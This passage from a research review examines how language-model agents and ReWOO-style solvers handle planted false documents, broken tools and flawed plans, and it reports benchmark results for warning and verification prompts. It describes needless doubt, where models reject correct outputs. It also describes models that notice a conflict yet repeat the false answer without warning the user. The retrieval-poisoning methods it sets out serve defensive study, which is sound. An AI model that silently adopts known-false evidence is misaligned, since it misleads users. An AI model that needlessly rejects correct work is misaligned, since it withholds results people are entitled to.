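Voting produced a relative gain of 11% to 23% and recovered between a third and a half of the loss. The model doesn't have to recognize a fake passage, because the fake can only spoil the answer for its own group. However, voting takes more computation as the number of passages rises. It also works only if the sources' errors are independent, so it would have confirmed the error in the comic book run.

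Two other defences did worse. Giving the model more passages to dilute the fakes made little difference or did harm. A classifier that separated model-written from human-written text worked very well when it had been trained on the same kind of fakes, but performed close to chance when it had been trained on other model-written text.

Pan and colleagues also tested accidental errors, in a setup that closely resembles a ReWOO worker. They asked GPT-3.5 to write a background document for each question, without giving it a wrong answer to support. The mistakes in these documents lowered the score on the Wikipedia questions from 37.1 to 35.1, and on a set of questions about Covid news from 20.5 to 16.8. They don't report a score for these documents with the warning added.

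With very small models, the problem may have little to do with trust. In *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, Pandey (2026) gave Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, 200 questions with passages from a search system. The model scored 19.5% without the passages and 12.0% when told to answer from them. The instruction "Use context only if it helps; otherwise rely on your own knowledge" raised the score only to 12.5%, one more correct answer, although the model would have done better by ignoring the passages.

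The passages contained the answer to about 70 of the questions, but even on those the model scored higher without the passages (37.1%) than with them (28.6%). In a larger test, Pandey made sure the first passage contained the answer, but the model still failed nearly half of the questions it had answered correctly without passages. Exact-match scoring penalizes wordy replies, but most of the failures had no meaningful connection to the passage. Advice about when to trust a passage can't help much if the model struggles to use a correct one.

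More capable models often check the evidence without prompting, then adopt it anyway. Yang and colleagues examined the reasoning in runs where a model had adopted a false result from the code tool. Qwen3-30B, in its thinking mode, mentioned a conflict in 87.9% of these runs and wrote down the correct value in 73.0%. For the larger Qwen3-235B, the figures were 96.0% and 64.2%. Across the search and code tools, only 4.2% of the final answers in such runs warned the user.

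These models already check under the ordinary prompt used in these runs, so a warning that only asks for a check would request something they already do. The prompt also needs a rule for when the check fails, such as using the model's own calculation or reporting both values. The "Disclose" instruction in the same study took the second approach and told the model to state competing claims and the basis for each. It lowered adoption of planted search results by 2.9 points on matched questions, but had no clear effect on adoption with the summaries or the code tool.

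A source may still sway a model that has been told directly to disregard it. Guo and colleagues placed their "professor" and "dog" hints inside a passage that looked like a search result, and in one version added a warning that the excerpt was untrusted and that the model should not rely on its suggested answer. For the professor's hint in Qwen 3.5-2B, the warning cut the shift in log-odds toward the suggested answer by more than half, from 3.67 to 1.71. If the model would normally choose a wrong option 10% of the time, a shift of 3.67 would raise this to about 81%, and a shift of 1.71 would raise it to about 38%. Gemma 4-E2B showed a similar pattern. Both models are tiny. Nearly all of the suggested answers were also wrong, so the test couldn't measure how much the warning would hurt accuracy when a suggestion is right.

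### Needless doubt

A test of whether a model can reject false evidence must also include correct material, because otherwise a model that rejected everything would score perfectly. Lavinda (2026), in *Known Good, Known Bad*, compares this to calibrating a laboratory instrument with a sample of known value. Correct cases reveal *needless doubt*, which means rejecting or questioning material that is right.

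To try this on ChatGPT, Lavinda wrote up lab results for making adipic acid as a student might. One version was verified, and the other five each had a deliberate error. ChatGPT caught three of the five errors when Lavinda asked for a routine evaluation. Lavinda then told it that a teaching assistant had found something wrong, without giving details, and it caught the other two.

After the second message, ChatGPT did better on the flawed cases but also began to raise doubts about the verified one, though it kept its correct calculation of the yield. When Lavinda asked for a line-by-line audit, it called the melting point "almost too good" for a yield of about 55%. This is a poor reason for suspicion, because a modest amount of product can still be pure. The pilot shows what to measure, but Lavinda ran each case only once, so it can't show how often the problem occurs. The design also can't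 separate the effect of the teaching assistant from the effect of simply asking again.

The pilot also shows that a model can find an error without fixing it. One version of the results listed 2.75 litres of an ingredient instead of 2.75 millilitres. ChatGPT noticed the mistake on the second attempt but kept the yield of 51.2% that it had calculated from the wrong unit. With the unit corrected, the yield is about 55.5%. A solver that flags bad evidence may need to redo every step that used it.

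The calculator study gives firmer evidence of needless doubt. When the models had to accept or reject outputs, the disclaimer lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy with step-by-step reasoning from 70% to 67%. It had raised the model's accuracy with a broken calculator from 46% to 81%, but in the accept-or-reject test half of the outputs were correct. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 and Command-R mostly erred by accepting wrong outputs until they received extra cues such as the disclaimer, and then mostly by rejecting correct ones. The larger models weren't biased towards either error. Step-by-step reasoning also caused false rejections, because models sometimes miscopied the sum and then rejected the calculator's correct result.

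Sun and colleagues don't report how often the warned models gave the right answer when the calculator worked, but the table above gives a rough worst case for GPT-3.5. If the disclaimer made it ignore the calculator completely, its accuracy on correct outputs would fall 19 points, from 98.7% to 79.7%. The disclaimer raised accuracy on wrong outputs by 35 points, so in this worst case it would improve overall accuracy only if the calculator were wrong more than 35% of the time, and a calculator that unreliable should be replaced. The loss would be much smaller if the model used its own sum only as a check.

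The table shows Yang and colleagues' results, averaged over six models. "Correct" is accuracy when the tool results were correct (higher is better), and "false" is how often the models adopted a planted error (lower is better). "Verify" is an instruction to carry out one new search or check when a result conflicts with what the model knows.

| Tool and measure | No added instruction | "Compare" | "Verify" |
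|---|---|---|---|
| Search, correct | 94.2 | 90.9 | 94.2 |
| Search, false | 75.4 | 67.6 | 70.0 |
| Summaries, correct | 68.1 | 63.7 | 69.9 |
| Summaries, false | 39.0 | 29.3 | 35.2 |
| Code, correct | 99.8 | 100.0 | 99.9 |
| Code, false | 40.2 | 31.2 | 30.4 |

In the code test, both instructions reduced errors without measurable harm. The model can work out arithmetic independently, so checking doesn't have to make it doubt correct results. "Compare" did more harm in the other two tests. On matched search questions, it lowered adoption of planted errors by 5.3 points but also lowered accuracy on correct results by 3.3 points, so it would help overall only if more than about 38% of search results were false. This estimate favors the instruction, because a model that rejects a planted answer may still give a different wrong one.

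The search average combines very different results across models. Qwen3-30B's accuracy with correct results fell from 90.7% to 71.5%, while the average for the other five models hardly changed (94.9% against 94.8%). Qwen3-30B also received the planted answer in only about half of its "Compare" runs, compared with 90% of its ordinary runs, probably because it had started answering from stored knowledge without a proper search. A ReWOO solver can't skip the search, since the workers have already run it, so it might lose less accuracy under the same instruction.

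In the summaries, the loss was largest for the novels, where accuracy with correct reports fell from 60.0% to 49.5%. The models may have distrusted correct reports, or they may have written about familiar books from memory.

The "verify" instruction avoided nearly all of these losses. It applies only when the model finds a conflict, and it gives the model a way to settle the conflict besides trusting its memory. A ReWOO solver has no tools, so it could verify only by redoing a calculation or comparing the evidence already in its prompt.

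A prompt can also cause needless doubt by making it easy to decline to answer, as the permission to be unsure probably did in the test by Mazuryk and colleagues. A warning that doesn't mention declining leaves it unclear whether an unsure solver should decline, guess or fall back on stored knowledge.

### Error rates, scores and checklists

Developers can be more specific than "the tool can make mistakes" by stating an error rate, attaching a score to each result or listing the mistakes to look for.

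*Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (Nguyen, Jiang and Kong, 2026) calculates how an ideal reader would use a stated error rate in a simple prediction problem. The reader has to predict a number that a hidden rule produces from five inputs. The prompt describes the rule and may also include worked examples. The description has a probability *p* of being about the right task. With no examples, the ideal reader multiplies the description's prediction by *p*.

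A very precise description that is always about the right task improves the prediction as much as 106 examples would. If there is a 10% chance that it is about the wrong task, it is worth only 4.7 examples. But once the reader has seen 100 examples, the same unreliable description is worth another 83.5, because the reader can check it against the examples. These figures apply only to this problem, but the same reasoning applies to a solver that knows a worker's error rate. The solver can do little except lower its confidence, unless it also has stored knowledge or a second source to check against.

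Nguyen and colleagues found that language models used a reliability stated in the prompt mainly when they could reason before answering. They also trained small networks from scratch on the same problem. A network trained with descriptions that were right 90% of the time gave them a weight of about 0.88, even in a test where every description was right. Its input included no error rate, so it could not adjust to the change. A solver given only a vague warning may similarly default to the weight its training rewarded.

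Sun and colleagues attached a confidence score between 0 and 1 to each calculator output. They computed the score by comparing the output with the true answer, so it revealed information that no real calculator would have. The score helped the weaker models judge outputs. When the models reasoned step by step, adding it to the disclaimer raised GPT-3.5's result on the accept-or-reject test from 67% to 83% and Command-R's from 68% to 80%.

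A less informative confidence score can make a model's judgments worse. In a second experiment, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged whether a household robot's next action would succeed, and the score was only the success rate of the robot's last five actions. When the models reasoned step by step, adding the score lowered F1, a measure that penalizes both misses and false alarms, from 57 to 52 for GPT-4o and from 64 to 62 for Gemini.

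Yang and colleagues labelled web search results that contained planted errors and told the models to consider the labels. On average, the models adopted the errors 70.3% of the time when the label was "low" reliability, 74.9% when it was "high", and 75.4% when there was no label. With numerical labels, the rate was 71.5% for a reliability of 0.10 and 73.7% for 0.95. Lower ratings therefore reduced adoption, but the models still adopted most of the errors from results labelled 10% reliable. Without the instruction to consider them, the labels had no clear effect. Only false results received labels, so the experiment can't show whether a "low" label would make models needlessly doubt a correct result.

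For the calculator, Sun and colleagues wrote a checklist of four questions about the sign, the size, the last digit and the other digits, matching the ways they had broken it. Even so, the checklist did only slightly better than the disclaimer for GPT-4 (91% against 89% on the broken calculator, with step-by-step reasoning) and worse for Command-R+ (76% against 84%).

The checklist was more useful for judging the robot's actions, where failures take less obvious forms. One item pointed out that an action can fail if the object is too far away. Without step-by-step reasoning, Gemini's F1 rose from 49 to 63 with the checklist, compared with 55 for a plain disclaimer. With reasoning, the gain from the checklist was only one point. None of the cues helped much when the models judged what the robot's object detector had found. The models tended to reject detections that were good enough for the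 task, and did especially badly when the detector had made no mistakes.

A checklist for a ReWOO solver could target the failures in the sample runs by having the solver check whether a short answer came from a worker model, whether its context contained any support for it, and whether the dates fit the question. The solver could make the first check only if the prompt showed the tool calls. No one has published a test of such a checklist with a ReWOO solver, and the mixed results for GPT-4 and Command-R+ suggest that a developer should compare it with a plain disclaimer before relying on it.

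### Warnings and newer models

Yang and colleagues tested their added instructions on small and mid-sized models from 2025 and 2026, but not on the strongest ones. They ran the search test without the added instructions on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6. All four adopted roughly half of the plausible planted answers. Even on questions they had answered correctly without tools, they gave the planted answer 33% to 40% of the time. These models therefore had plenty of room to improve, though newer models from the same companies have since replaced some of them.

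Among the mid-sized models, GPT-5.4-mini solved 93.1% of the arithmetic problems on its own but adopted 48.8% of the false results from the code tool. The "Compare" instruction cut this to 23.7%. Muse-Glimmer-30B adopted only 4.9% without the instruction, and adding it made no real difference. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 differed in the same way with the broken calculator in 2024. An instruction to check helps most when a model can do the task but copies the tool's answer instead. The imaging study by Roy and colleagues is consistent with this, since Claude Opus 5 had almost no errors to correct when the false finding came from a tool.

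How the evidence reaches the model may matter more than the warning. When Yang and colleagues put the false arithmetic results directly into the prompt instead of returning them from a tool call, average adoption fell from 40.2% to between 1.8% and 3.8%. The models could no longer call the tool, so they probably did the arithmetic themselves. Adoption of false search results did not fall. It was 75.4% when the results came from a tool, 77.4% when they appeared as something the user had found, and 82.7% when they appeared under the heading "Context".

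A ReWOO solver also gets its evidence as text in the prompt, so a current model in that role may need little warning about a wrong calculator result. It is much more likely to accept a plausible but wrong name from a search, and the instructions in this study helped least with that kind of error.

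## When the supplied plan is wrong

ReWOO warns the solver to be careful with the plans as well as the evidence. Evidence consists of factual claims, so the solver can compare it with what it already knows. That check can miss a bad plan, because a plan with no false statements can still send the workers to look for the wrong facts, or for facts they can't find.

If a plan omits a necessary lookup, the solver's prompt lacks the evidence that lookup would have returned. The solver has to detect this gap rather than reject a wrong answer, and it can't call a worker to fill it.

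### How plans go wrong

Suppose the question is how old the director of *The Crow* was when the film came out. A sound plan is to find the director, the director's date of birth and the film's release date, then calculate the age.

| Plan error | Example | What the solver receives |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decomposition | The plan looks up the lead actor's date of birth | A correct date for the wrong person |
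| Missing step | The plan never looks up the release date | A date of birth with nothing to compare it to |
| Wrong tool | The plan searches for the director on Yelp, a site for business reviews | Restaurants, or nothing |
| False presupposition | The plan assumes that the director's page gives an age | A page without an age, then a worker's guess |

Another common error is putting steps in the wrong order. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) defines planning errors to include wrong order, wrong sub-goals and missing prerequisites. In database work, a sequence of operations can do irreversible damage even if each one is valid by itself.

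Software can catch few of these errors by checking the plan's form. *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs* (2026) describes plans as graphs whose links show which steps depend on others. A planner can add needless links, or divide the work too finely or too coarsely, and the graph will still be valid. The proposed system can't fix these mistakes without a new version of the plan.

The false presupposition in the table comes from the ReWOO paper. While examining failed runs, Xu and colleagues found plans to look up a person on Wikipedia and then have a worker model extract the person's age from the result. The plans looked reasonable, but sometimes the result didn't contain an age. The comic book run failed in the same way, because its second step depended on Polito's biography identifying a comic book.

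A bad plan can also lead the model to retrieve the wrong evidence. *Can We Further Elicit Reasoning in LLMs?* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from programming, where the task is to find, as fast as possible, the longest stretch of a text without a repeated character. The model wrongly assumes that the best method takes time proportional to the square of the text's length. It then retrieves a textbook solution to a different problem that does take that long, and writes a slow program. The textbook is correct, so a solver that checked only the evidence would find nothing false.

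### ReWOO's planner tests

In 2023, Xu and colleagues tested whether a model much smaller than GPT-3.5 could write the plans. They had GPT-3.5 write 4,000 plans for questions from HotpotQA and TriviaQA, kept the roughly 2,000 that led to correct answers, and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on them. With this model as the planner, ReWOO was roughly as accurate on HotpotQA, TriviaQA and StrategyQA as it was with GPT-3.5, which Xu and colleagues estimated to be 25 times the size.

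The result shows that planning for these questions was easy to imitate, but it doesn't show that the plans were good. GPT-3.5 could answer most TriviaQA questions without any plan, so a poor plan could have survived the filter because a worker or the solver already knew the answer. The plans were also short, typically two or three steps in the worked examples.

The planner mattered more than the executor in *PEAR* (2025), a benchmark for systems that pair the two. Most pairings scored around 65% or higher, but those with Gemini 2.0 Flash as the planner scored only about 30%. This was true even when the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash carried out the plan. With a strong planner, the choice of executor made less difference.

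Xu and colleagues also studied how extra tools affect planning. They looked at 20 HotpotQA questions that ReWOO had answered correctly with two tools but incorrectly with seven. In 17 of them, the plan misused a tool, for example by searching for a celebrity on Yelp. The sample shows how extra tools can do harm, but not how often, because it leaves out questions that the extra tools helped answer. Adding Google, for instance, temporarily raised accuracy.

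### Why a fixed plan can't react

The planner never receives any results, so a failed search can't make it loop the way *ReAct* does, but it also can't use helpful results. Wrong results still pass from one step to the next.

Xu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a simulated household task, in which an agent has to put a vase in a safe. The room contains 26 other places where the vase might be, including 12 shelves, five drawers and four cabinets. A planner that can't look has to include all 26 in its plan, whereas an agent that looks before each decision can stop when it finds the vase. If there is one vase and every place is equally likely, that agent will check 13.5 places on average.

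*Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared cautious agents, which planned only from what they had observed, with bold agents, which guessed the missing facts and planned all the way to the goal. The bold agents made a new plan whenever an action failed. In one test, the agents had to reach a coin in a nine-room building without knowing how the rooms were connected.

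The bold and cautious agents had similar success rates, but the bold agents had many more failed attempts in the coin task. The bold agents needed about 40% fewer model calls than the cautious agents when they received accurate statistics about typical layouts, and about the same number without the statistics.

Some of the models wrote a formal map, and a separate program calculated the route from it. In these maps, the bold agents treated the supplied statistics, such as room 3 being west of room 8 in 83% of cases, almost as facts. Their instructions encouraged this by requiring an assumed value for every gap. All the statistics were accurate, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen with misleading ones.

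A ReWOO planner writes its plan once and cannot revise it. If the plan depends on five independent assumptions, each 83% likely to be true, the chance that all five hold is 39%.

Letting a model revise its plan doesn't always improve results. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, three open models tried household tasks with a fixed plan and with one they could revise after each step. Revision raised the success rate from 56% to 63% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, from 55% to 66% for Qwen3.6-35B and from 52% to 55% for Gemma-4-26B. But on a set of software bugs, revision lowered the share fixed by two of the three models, from 30% to 24% for Qwen and from 25% to 17% for Gemma.

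### Judging a robot's next move

Before a system can revise its plan, it has to recognize that something has gone wrong. Sun and colleagues tested this in a 2024 experiment with a household robot. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro had to accept or reject each output from one of two tools, given an image from the robot's viewpoint and a description of the task.

One tool was an object detector, and the other was an "action planner" that proposed the robot's next move. The action planner's job was much narrower than a ReWOO planner's, since it didn't break a task into steps. The models judged 490 proposed moves and 214 detector outputs.

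The correct response to a detector output depended on the task. Mistaking a tomato for an apple is serious if the robot needs the tomato, but mislabelling bread on the counter doesn't matter if the task doesn't involve it. With step-by-step reasoning and no warning, GPT-4o had an F1 score of 68 and Gemini 67, both higher than their scores on the proposed moves. They often rejected usable detections, which suggests that they could identify mistakes but not which ones mattered for the task.

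A solver shouldn't reject a plan merely because it is imperfect. A needless lookup usually only wastes time, although leaving out a necessary one can make the question unanswerable.

The models had more trouble judging moving forward than judging actions involving objects, which gave them more clues, even though moving forward looks like the easiest action to judge. They could also learn from earlier failures. In one case, the robot had alternated between failing to open something and successfully moving forward, and the model inferred that it had probably tried to open the microwave from too far away.

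### Systems that revise their plans

*Beyond Entangled Planning* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes Task-Decoupled Planning, a method meant to limit how much of a plan has to change after a failure. A supervisor model divides the task into sub-tasks and records which ones depend on others. A planner and an executor then work on each sub-task, seeing only that sub-task's history and the results it depends on. If something unexpected happens, the planner rewrites only that sub-task's plan.

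In one example, a traveller wants to visit two cities in Illinois and return to Colorado Springs. The system finds no return flight from Peoria on the planned date, so it looks for other transport without repeating the hotel search. If the new route doesn't fit the original dates and budget, the hotel plan has to change too. To handle such cases, the supervisor reviews the results after each batch of sub-tasks and can add, remove or rewrite the remaining ones.

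Li and colleagues tested four methods on 100 HotpotQA questions. The table shows the percentage answered correctly.

| Method | How it handles the plan | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought with an initial plan | Never revises it | 55 | 61 |
| Plan-and-Act | Revises the whole plan | 57 | 48 |
| *ReAct* | Decides one step at a time | 72 | 73 |
| Task-Decoupled Planning | Revises one sub-task at a time | 73 | 69 |

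Task-Decoupled Planning did much better than Plan-and-Act and generated about 82% less text. Its accuracy was within a few points of ReAct's, a difference that could easily be chance with 100 questions. The study doesn't compare how much text Task-Decoupled Planning and ReAct generated.

Revising the whole plan hardly helped DeepSeek and seems to have hurt GPT-4o. With Plan-and-Act, GPT-4o finished only about 59 of the 100 questions, though it got 81% of those right. It may have used up its 30-step limit on revisions.

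None of the methods could reliably plan a whole trip. In the best result on 120 travel tasks, 2.5% of plans met every requirement. Task-Decoupled Planning produced one such plan with DeepSeek and none with GPT-4o. Travel requirements affect one another, so fixing one part of a plan can break another.

*Plan-and-Patch* (2026) makes repairs smaller still. Its planner records an expected result for each action. After a failure, a detector selects the smallest set of steps that conflict with what happened, or none if it can't identify a faulty step. The model then rewrites only the selected steps.

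Recording expected results could help a ReWOO solver too. If the plan listed "a page giving the person's age" as the expected result, the solver could more easily notice that the age was missing. An expected result wouldn't have exposed the comic book error, though, because "The Rocketeer." is the kind of answer the step was supposed to return.

### What models do with a flawed plan

Few experiments change only the plan. *From Plan to Action* by Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) comes closest, covering 21,120 runs of a coding agent with four models. The standard plan for fixing a bug was to find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, change the code and test the change. Liu and colleagues removed the plan, left out or added steps, changed their order, or repeated the plan every five steps as a reminder.

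The study concluded that an incomplete plan did more harm than no plan. GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small often wrote a test to reproduce the bug when they had no plan, but did so less consistently when the plan left out only that step. Both models seem to have treated the omission as an instruction, and they solved noticeably fewer problems. DeepSeek-V3 did only slightly worse when the plan left out the final testing step, which it often skipped anyway. DeepSeek-R1 did much worse with incomplete plans, but many of its runs failed because it wrote tool calls in the wrong format.

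The models sometimes overrode a plan whose steps were in a bad order. When the plan put the code change before the test that reproduces the bug, Devstral-small still wrote the test first. DeepSeek-V3 often followed the new order and solved 196 problems instead of 191, but Liu and colleagues found no difference after accounting for random variation between runs. Whether a model repairs a plan may therefore depend on whether it learned a different routine in training.

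Even the standard plan was wrong for some bugs. Without it, each model solved 11 to 34 problems that it had failed to solve with it, although only 4 to 16 of these remained after Liu and colleagues accounted for random variation. In the cases they inspected, the model followed the plan and wrote a test, but the test was faulty, so the model kept changing the code without success. Like the plan to find an age on Wikipedia, the standard plan depended on a step that might not work.

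A model may also escape a bad plan by not following it. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, step-by-step agents received a plan in their prompt but were free to depart from it. On three of the four benchmarks, they completed the plan's steps in order in 12% to 45% of runs, depending on the model. These figures are rough, because human judges often disagreed about whether a run had followed its plan. On the household tasks, another model's ratings of plan quality had almost no correlation with success (at most 0.18, where 1 is a perfect correlation).

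These agents could see the results of their actions and change course, which a ReWOO solver can't do. Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault*, studied a chain of models closer to the solver's position. They ran 120 arithmetic problems through four stages and put a false step and a wrong value into the first stage's output.

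With a planted error, Qwen3-14B solved about 21% of the problems when each later stage received only the previous stage's message, and 60% when the later stages also received the original problem. Without the error, it solved 57% and 87%, respectively. Most of the recovery came from giving the problem to the stage immediately after the error.

A faulty message can leave a model less accurate than a message with no useful information. Bu and colleagues replaced the faulty message with an uninformative line, keeping the original problem visible in both cases. This raised accuracy by 21 points for Phi-4 and 12.5 for Llama-3.1-8B, but made no clear difference for the two Qwen models. All four are small open models, tested without a separate reasoning mode.

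ReWOO's solver always receives the original question, so it could recover from a badly planned calculation in the same way. Recovering from a missing fact would be harder.

### Continuing from a partial solution

Other experiments give a model the start of a flawed solution and let it continue. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), researchers inserted errors into a model's reasoning, and the model often still reached the correct answer. But *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) reports that models restarted partway through their own wrong solution typically continue with the same mistake. This may be because models are prone to repeating their own mistakes, unlike errors inserted by someone else.

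A model's chance of recovering from a wrong solution also depends on how much of that solution it keeps. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) cut failed solutions to competition maths problems at ten points and had Qwen3-4B continue from each one 16 times. In the examples shown, the model often recovered from the shorter beginnings, but past a certain length its success rate dropped sharply and stayed low. A planner that revises early may therefore have a better chance of recovering than a solver that sees the whole flawed plan at the end.

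A partial solution mixes decisions about what to do with statements of fact, so these experiments can't separate the effects of a bad plan from those of bad evidence. *V-REX* (2025) comes closer by counting planning mistakes separately from mistakes in following a chain of questions about an image. It reports that models coped better with mistakes in following the chain than with planning mistakes. However, it only compares the number of mistakes with the accuracy of the final answers, and harder questions could lead to both more mistakes and more wrong answers.

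A direct test of ReWOO would give the solver the same question and evidence with either the original plan sentences or misleading ones. A second test would remove one step along with its evidence, to see whether the solver detects the gap. The scoring could follow *Planning Takes More Than Token Prediction* (2026), in which a model receives a plan with one planted flaw. For full marks, the model must identify the faulty step, name the type of flaw and fix it without rewriting the rest of the plan.

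## Checking evidence before answering

A solver that suspects a faulty step or a false result can either check it or express doubt. Checking means doing something that could show the evidence is wrong, such as redoing a calculation, comparing a summary with the records behind it, or searching again. Writing "this may be inaccurate" isn't a check, because a solver can write that about true evidence as easily as about false. ReWOO warns the solver to be cautious but doesn't mention any check.

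In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction. They studied ten agents that work through a computer's command line. They counted a step as verification only if the agent obtained outside evidence about its solution, for example by running a test, and not if it merely announced that the work was finished.

Hedging is sometimes associated with worse results. In *Don't Blindly Trust It*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B misleading search results, and the runs with more hedging after the first result failed more often. Expressions of confidence don't reliably indicate success either. The shopping agents in *CAVEAT* (2026) often said they had searched enough, in both failed and successful runs.

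Caution can still prevent some false claims, such as reporting a success that didn't happen, but it can't supply a missing answer. In *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026), checking a system's actual state after an action made agents' final reports more accurate overall, but it didn't improve accuracy for a GPT model that already reported its results conservatively.

Checks also miss many wrong solutions. Luo and colleagues' agents checked 99.5% of their complete solutions, but the checks caught only 61% of the wrong ones, and the agents repaired only 49% of those. On average, 32% of solutions were right before any check, compared with 52% of those that passed one. A pass was therefore weak evidence that a solution was right, although a reported error was real 93% of the time.

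Even a check that catches every misleading result may not lead to a right answer. Zhang and colleagues tried a filter that repeated each search and accepted the result only if the answers were consistent. With Qwen2.5-7B, the filter rejected nearly all the misleading results in the hardest setting, but accuracy improved only a little because the model then had to rely on its own weak knowledge. With Llama-3.1-8B, the filter hurt performance.

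A checker also needs information that the first model lacked. In *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026), models judged whether a tool's output supported another model's answer. When the output omitted important disclosures, the checkers had the same incomplete text as the model they were checking, and they reversed most of their verdicts when given the fuller version. Similarly, a second model reading a ReWOO solver's prompt could catch a miscopied name, but it would have no information from a page that the workers never fetched.

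### One false summary among true records

*DRNOISE* (July 2026) is a benchmark that tests whether research agents check a direct claim against records that contradict it. Each of its 100 tasks has two sets of records. Either set is enough to work out the answer, but no single record states it. In the clean condition, the agent searches for these records in a large collection of background documents. The noisy condition adds one ordinary-looking summary that states a wrong answer.

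One task is to find the supplier that had a valid safety certificate at the end of March 2024 and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. The first set of records includes a directory of supplier codes, certificate expiry dates, and scheduled and actual arrival times. The agent has to join these to reach the answer, Brindle Components. The second set leads to the same company through payment accounts and gate logs. The false summary is a short trade article that names Orison Fabrication instead.

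The agents had one search tool, which returned excerpts from five documents at a time, and they could search up to 100 times. The table gives averages over three runs, in percent. The last column gives the commission error rate, which is the share of tasks solved in the clean condition for which the agent gave the summary's answer in the noisy condition.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Noisy accuracy | Commission errors |
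|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3 | 26.0 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7 | 1.0 | 98.1 |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0 | 1.0 | 96.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7 | 15.7 | 80.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.0 | 5.7 | 61.3 |

Adding one document lowered the scores of the four strong models by 66 to 88 points. Qwen3-32B's score fell by only 7 points, but it had solved few tasks to begin with.

These losses also occurred with a different agent and a different search method. In MiroFlow, another research agent, GPT-5.4's score fell from 70% to 22%. When the researchers replaced the search system with keyword matching, GPT-5.4 solved only 23 tasks in the clean condition and gave the false answer to all 23 in the noisy one. Yes-or-no questions, where any wrong answer matches the false summary, don't explain the pattern, because the commission error rate on the other tasks was at least 87% in one run of GPT-5.4.

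All 100 noisy searches in that run returned at least one true record along with the false summary, so the agents didn't fail for lack of any true evidence. But GPT-5.4 searched less than in the clean condition, 4.5 times per task on average instead of 7.1, and found a complete set of records on only 16 tasks instead of 45. It solved 81 tasks in the clean condition, so it often managed without a complete set, perhaps by combining records from both sets.

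The researchers also changed the source of the false claim. An official audit report misled GPT-5.4 about as often as the trade article, with commission errors of 82.7% and 84.0%. An anonymous forum post lowered the rate to 54.3% and raised noisy accuracy from 12 to 35 out of 100, but GPT-5.4 still gave up more than half of its correct answers. Search returned all three versions in at least 94 of 100 runs, so the difference came mostly from how GPT-5.4 used them. The forum post was both anonymous and hedged, so it isn't clear which of these lowered the error rate.

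### Telling an agent to verify

*DRNOISE* includes a test of three instructions, each added to the end of GPT-5.4's prompt in the noisy condition.

| Added instruction | Correct out of 100 | Commission errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 84.0% |
| Make sure the retrieved documents support the answer, and keep searching to confirm it | 28 | 69.1% |
| Cross-check any answer stated in a summary, and prefer the records if they conflict | 67 | 19.8% |
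| Cite at least two independent records, and follow the records if a summary conflicts | 64 | 21.0% |

The general instruction more than doubled accuracy, but most of the loss remained. One weakness is that an agent can follow much of the instruction without finding the error. For example, an agent that checks whether a document supports "Orison Fabrication" will find that the false summary does.

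The other two instructions worked much better, but *DRNOISE* calls them "attack-aware recovery probes" and doesn't treat them as fair defences. In this benchmark, the planted falsehood is always in a summary and the truth is always in the records, so an instruction to prefer records tells the agent which source to believe. A developer wouldn't usually know this in advance. On the open web, a record may be out of date and a summary may include the correction.

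The scores of 67 and 64 still show that GPT-5.4 could find and use the records on most tasks when it knew what to look for. The researchers kept the original clean run for comparison, so they didn't measure how much needless doubt the new prompts would cause when a summary is right.

In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) planted fake documents among the search results of agents that write long research reports, then counted how often the final report endorsed the false conclusion. They tested an instruction to treat retrieved information as unverified until reliable evidence supported it, and to qualify or leave out weak claims. The instruction gave no clue about which documents were false. In DeerFlow, an open-source agent, it lowered the rate of false endorsements from 60–76%, depending on the model, to 37–57%.

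Zhu and colleagues also had a second agent recheck each finished report claim by claim, which brought the rate to between 20% and 58%. Using both methods together gave the best results for two of the three models. For the third, Intern-S1-Pro, it gave a rate of 62%, worse than either method alone. The second agent searched the same contaminated collection, so it could find the fake documents again and accept them as confirmation.

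The three models in the DeerFlow test could recognize the fake documents. Zhu and colleagues kept a document only if five models with search tools, including these three, all judged it misleading. But the three models often accepted the documents when asked to write a report.

### Obtaining a refutation and using it

An agent can fail to reject a false answer because it never finds the evidence against it, or because it finds that evidence and doesn't act on it. *DRNOISE* separates the two with a formula. In the earlier rule for weighing evidence, *r* was the reliability of the evidence. Here, *r* is the probability that the agent obtains a refutation before it answers. The probability *d* of giving the false answer is then:

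*d* = (1 − *r*)δ₀ + *r*δ₁

δ₀ is the probability of giving the false answer without having obtained a refutation, and δ₁ is the probability of giving it anyway after obtaining one.

Suppose an agent obtains a refutation 30% of the time (*r*), and gives the false answer 90% of the time without one and 10% of the time with one. Its overall rate of false answers, *d*, is then 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 66%. If the agent never gave the false answer after obtaining a refutation, *d* would fall only to 63%, while raising *r* to 80% would lower it to 26%. Better searching would help little if the agent nearly always found the refutation but often ignored it.

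Refuting a wrong answer can take much less evidence than finding the right one. One late delivery in March rules out Orison Fabrication, but to establish that Brindle Components is the answer, the agent needs its certificate, all three of its deliveries, and some reason to exclude every other supplier.

The researchers examined three of GPT-5.4's failed runs in detail:

- In a search for a code name, the agent stopped after two searches. The records it had seen were compatible with both the true answer and the false one. In the clean condition, it had searched four times and answered correctly.
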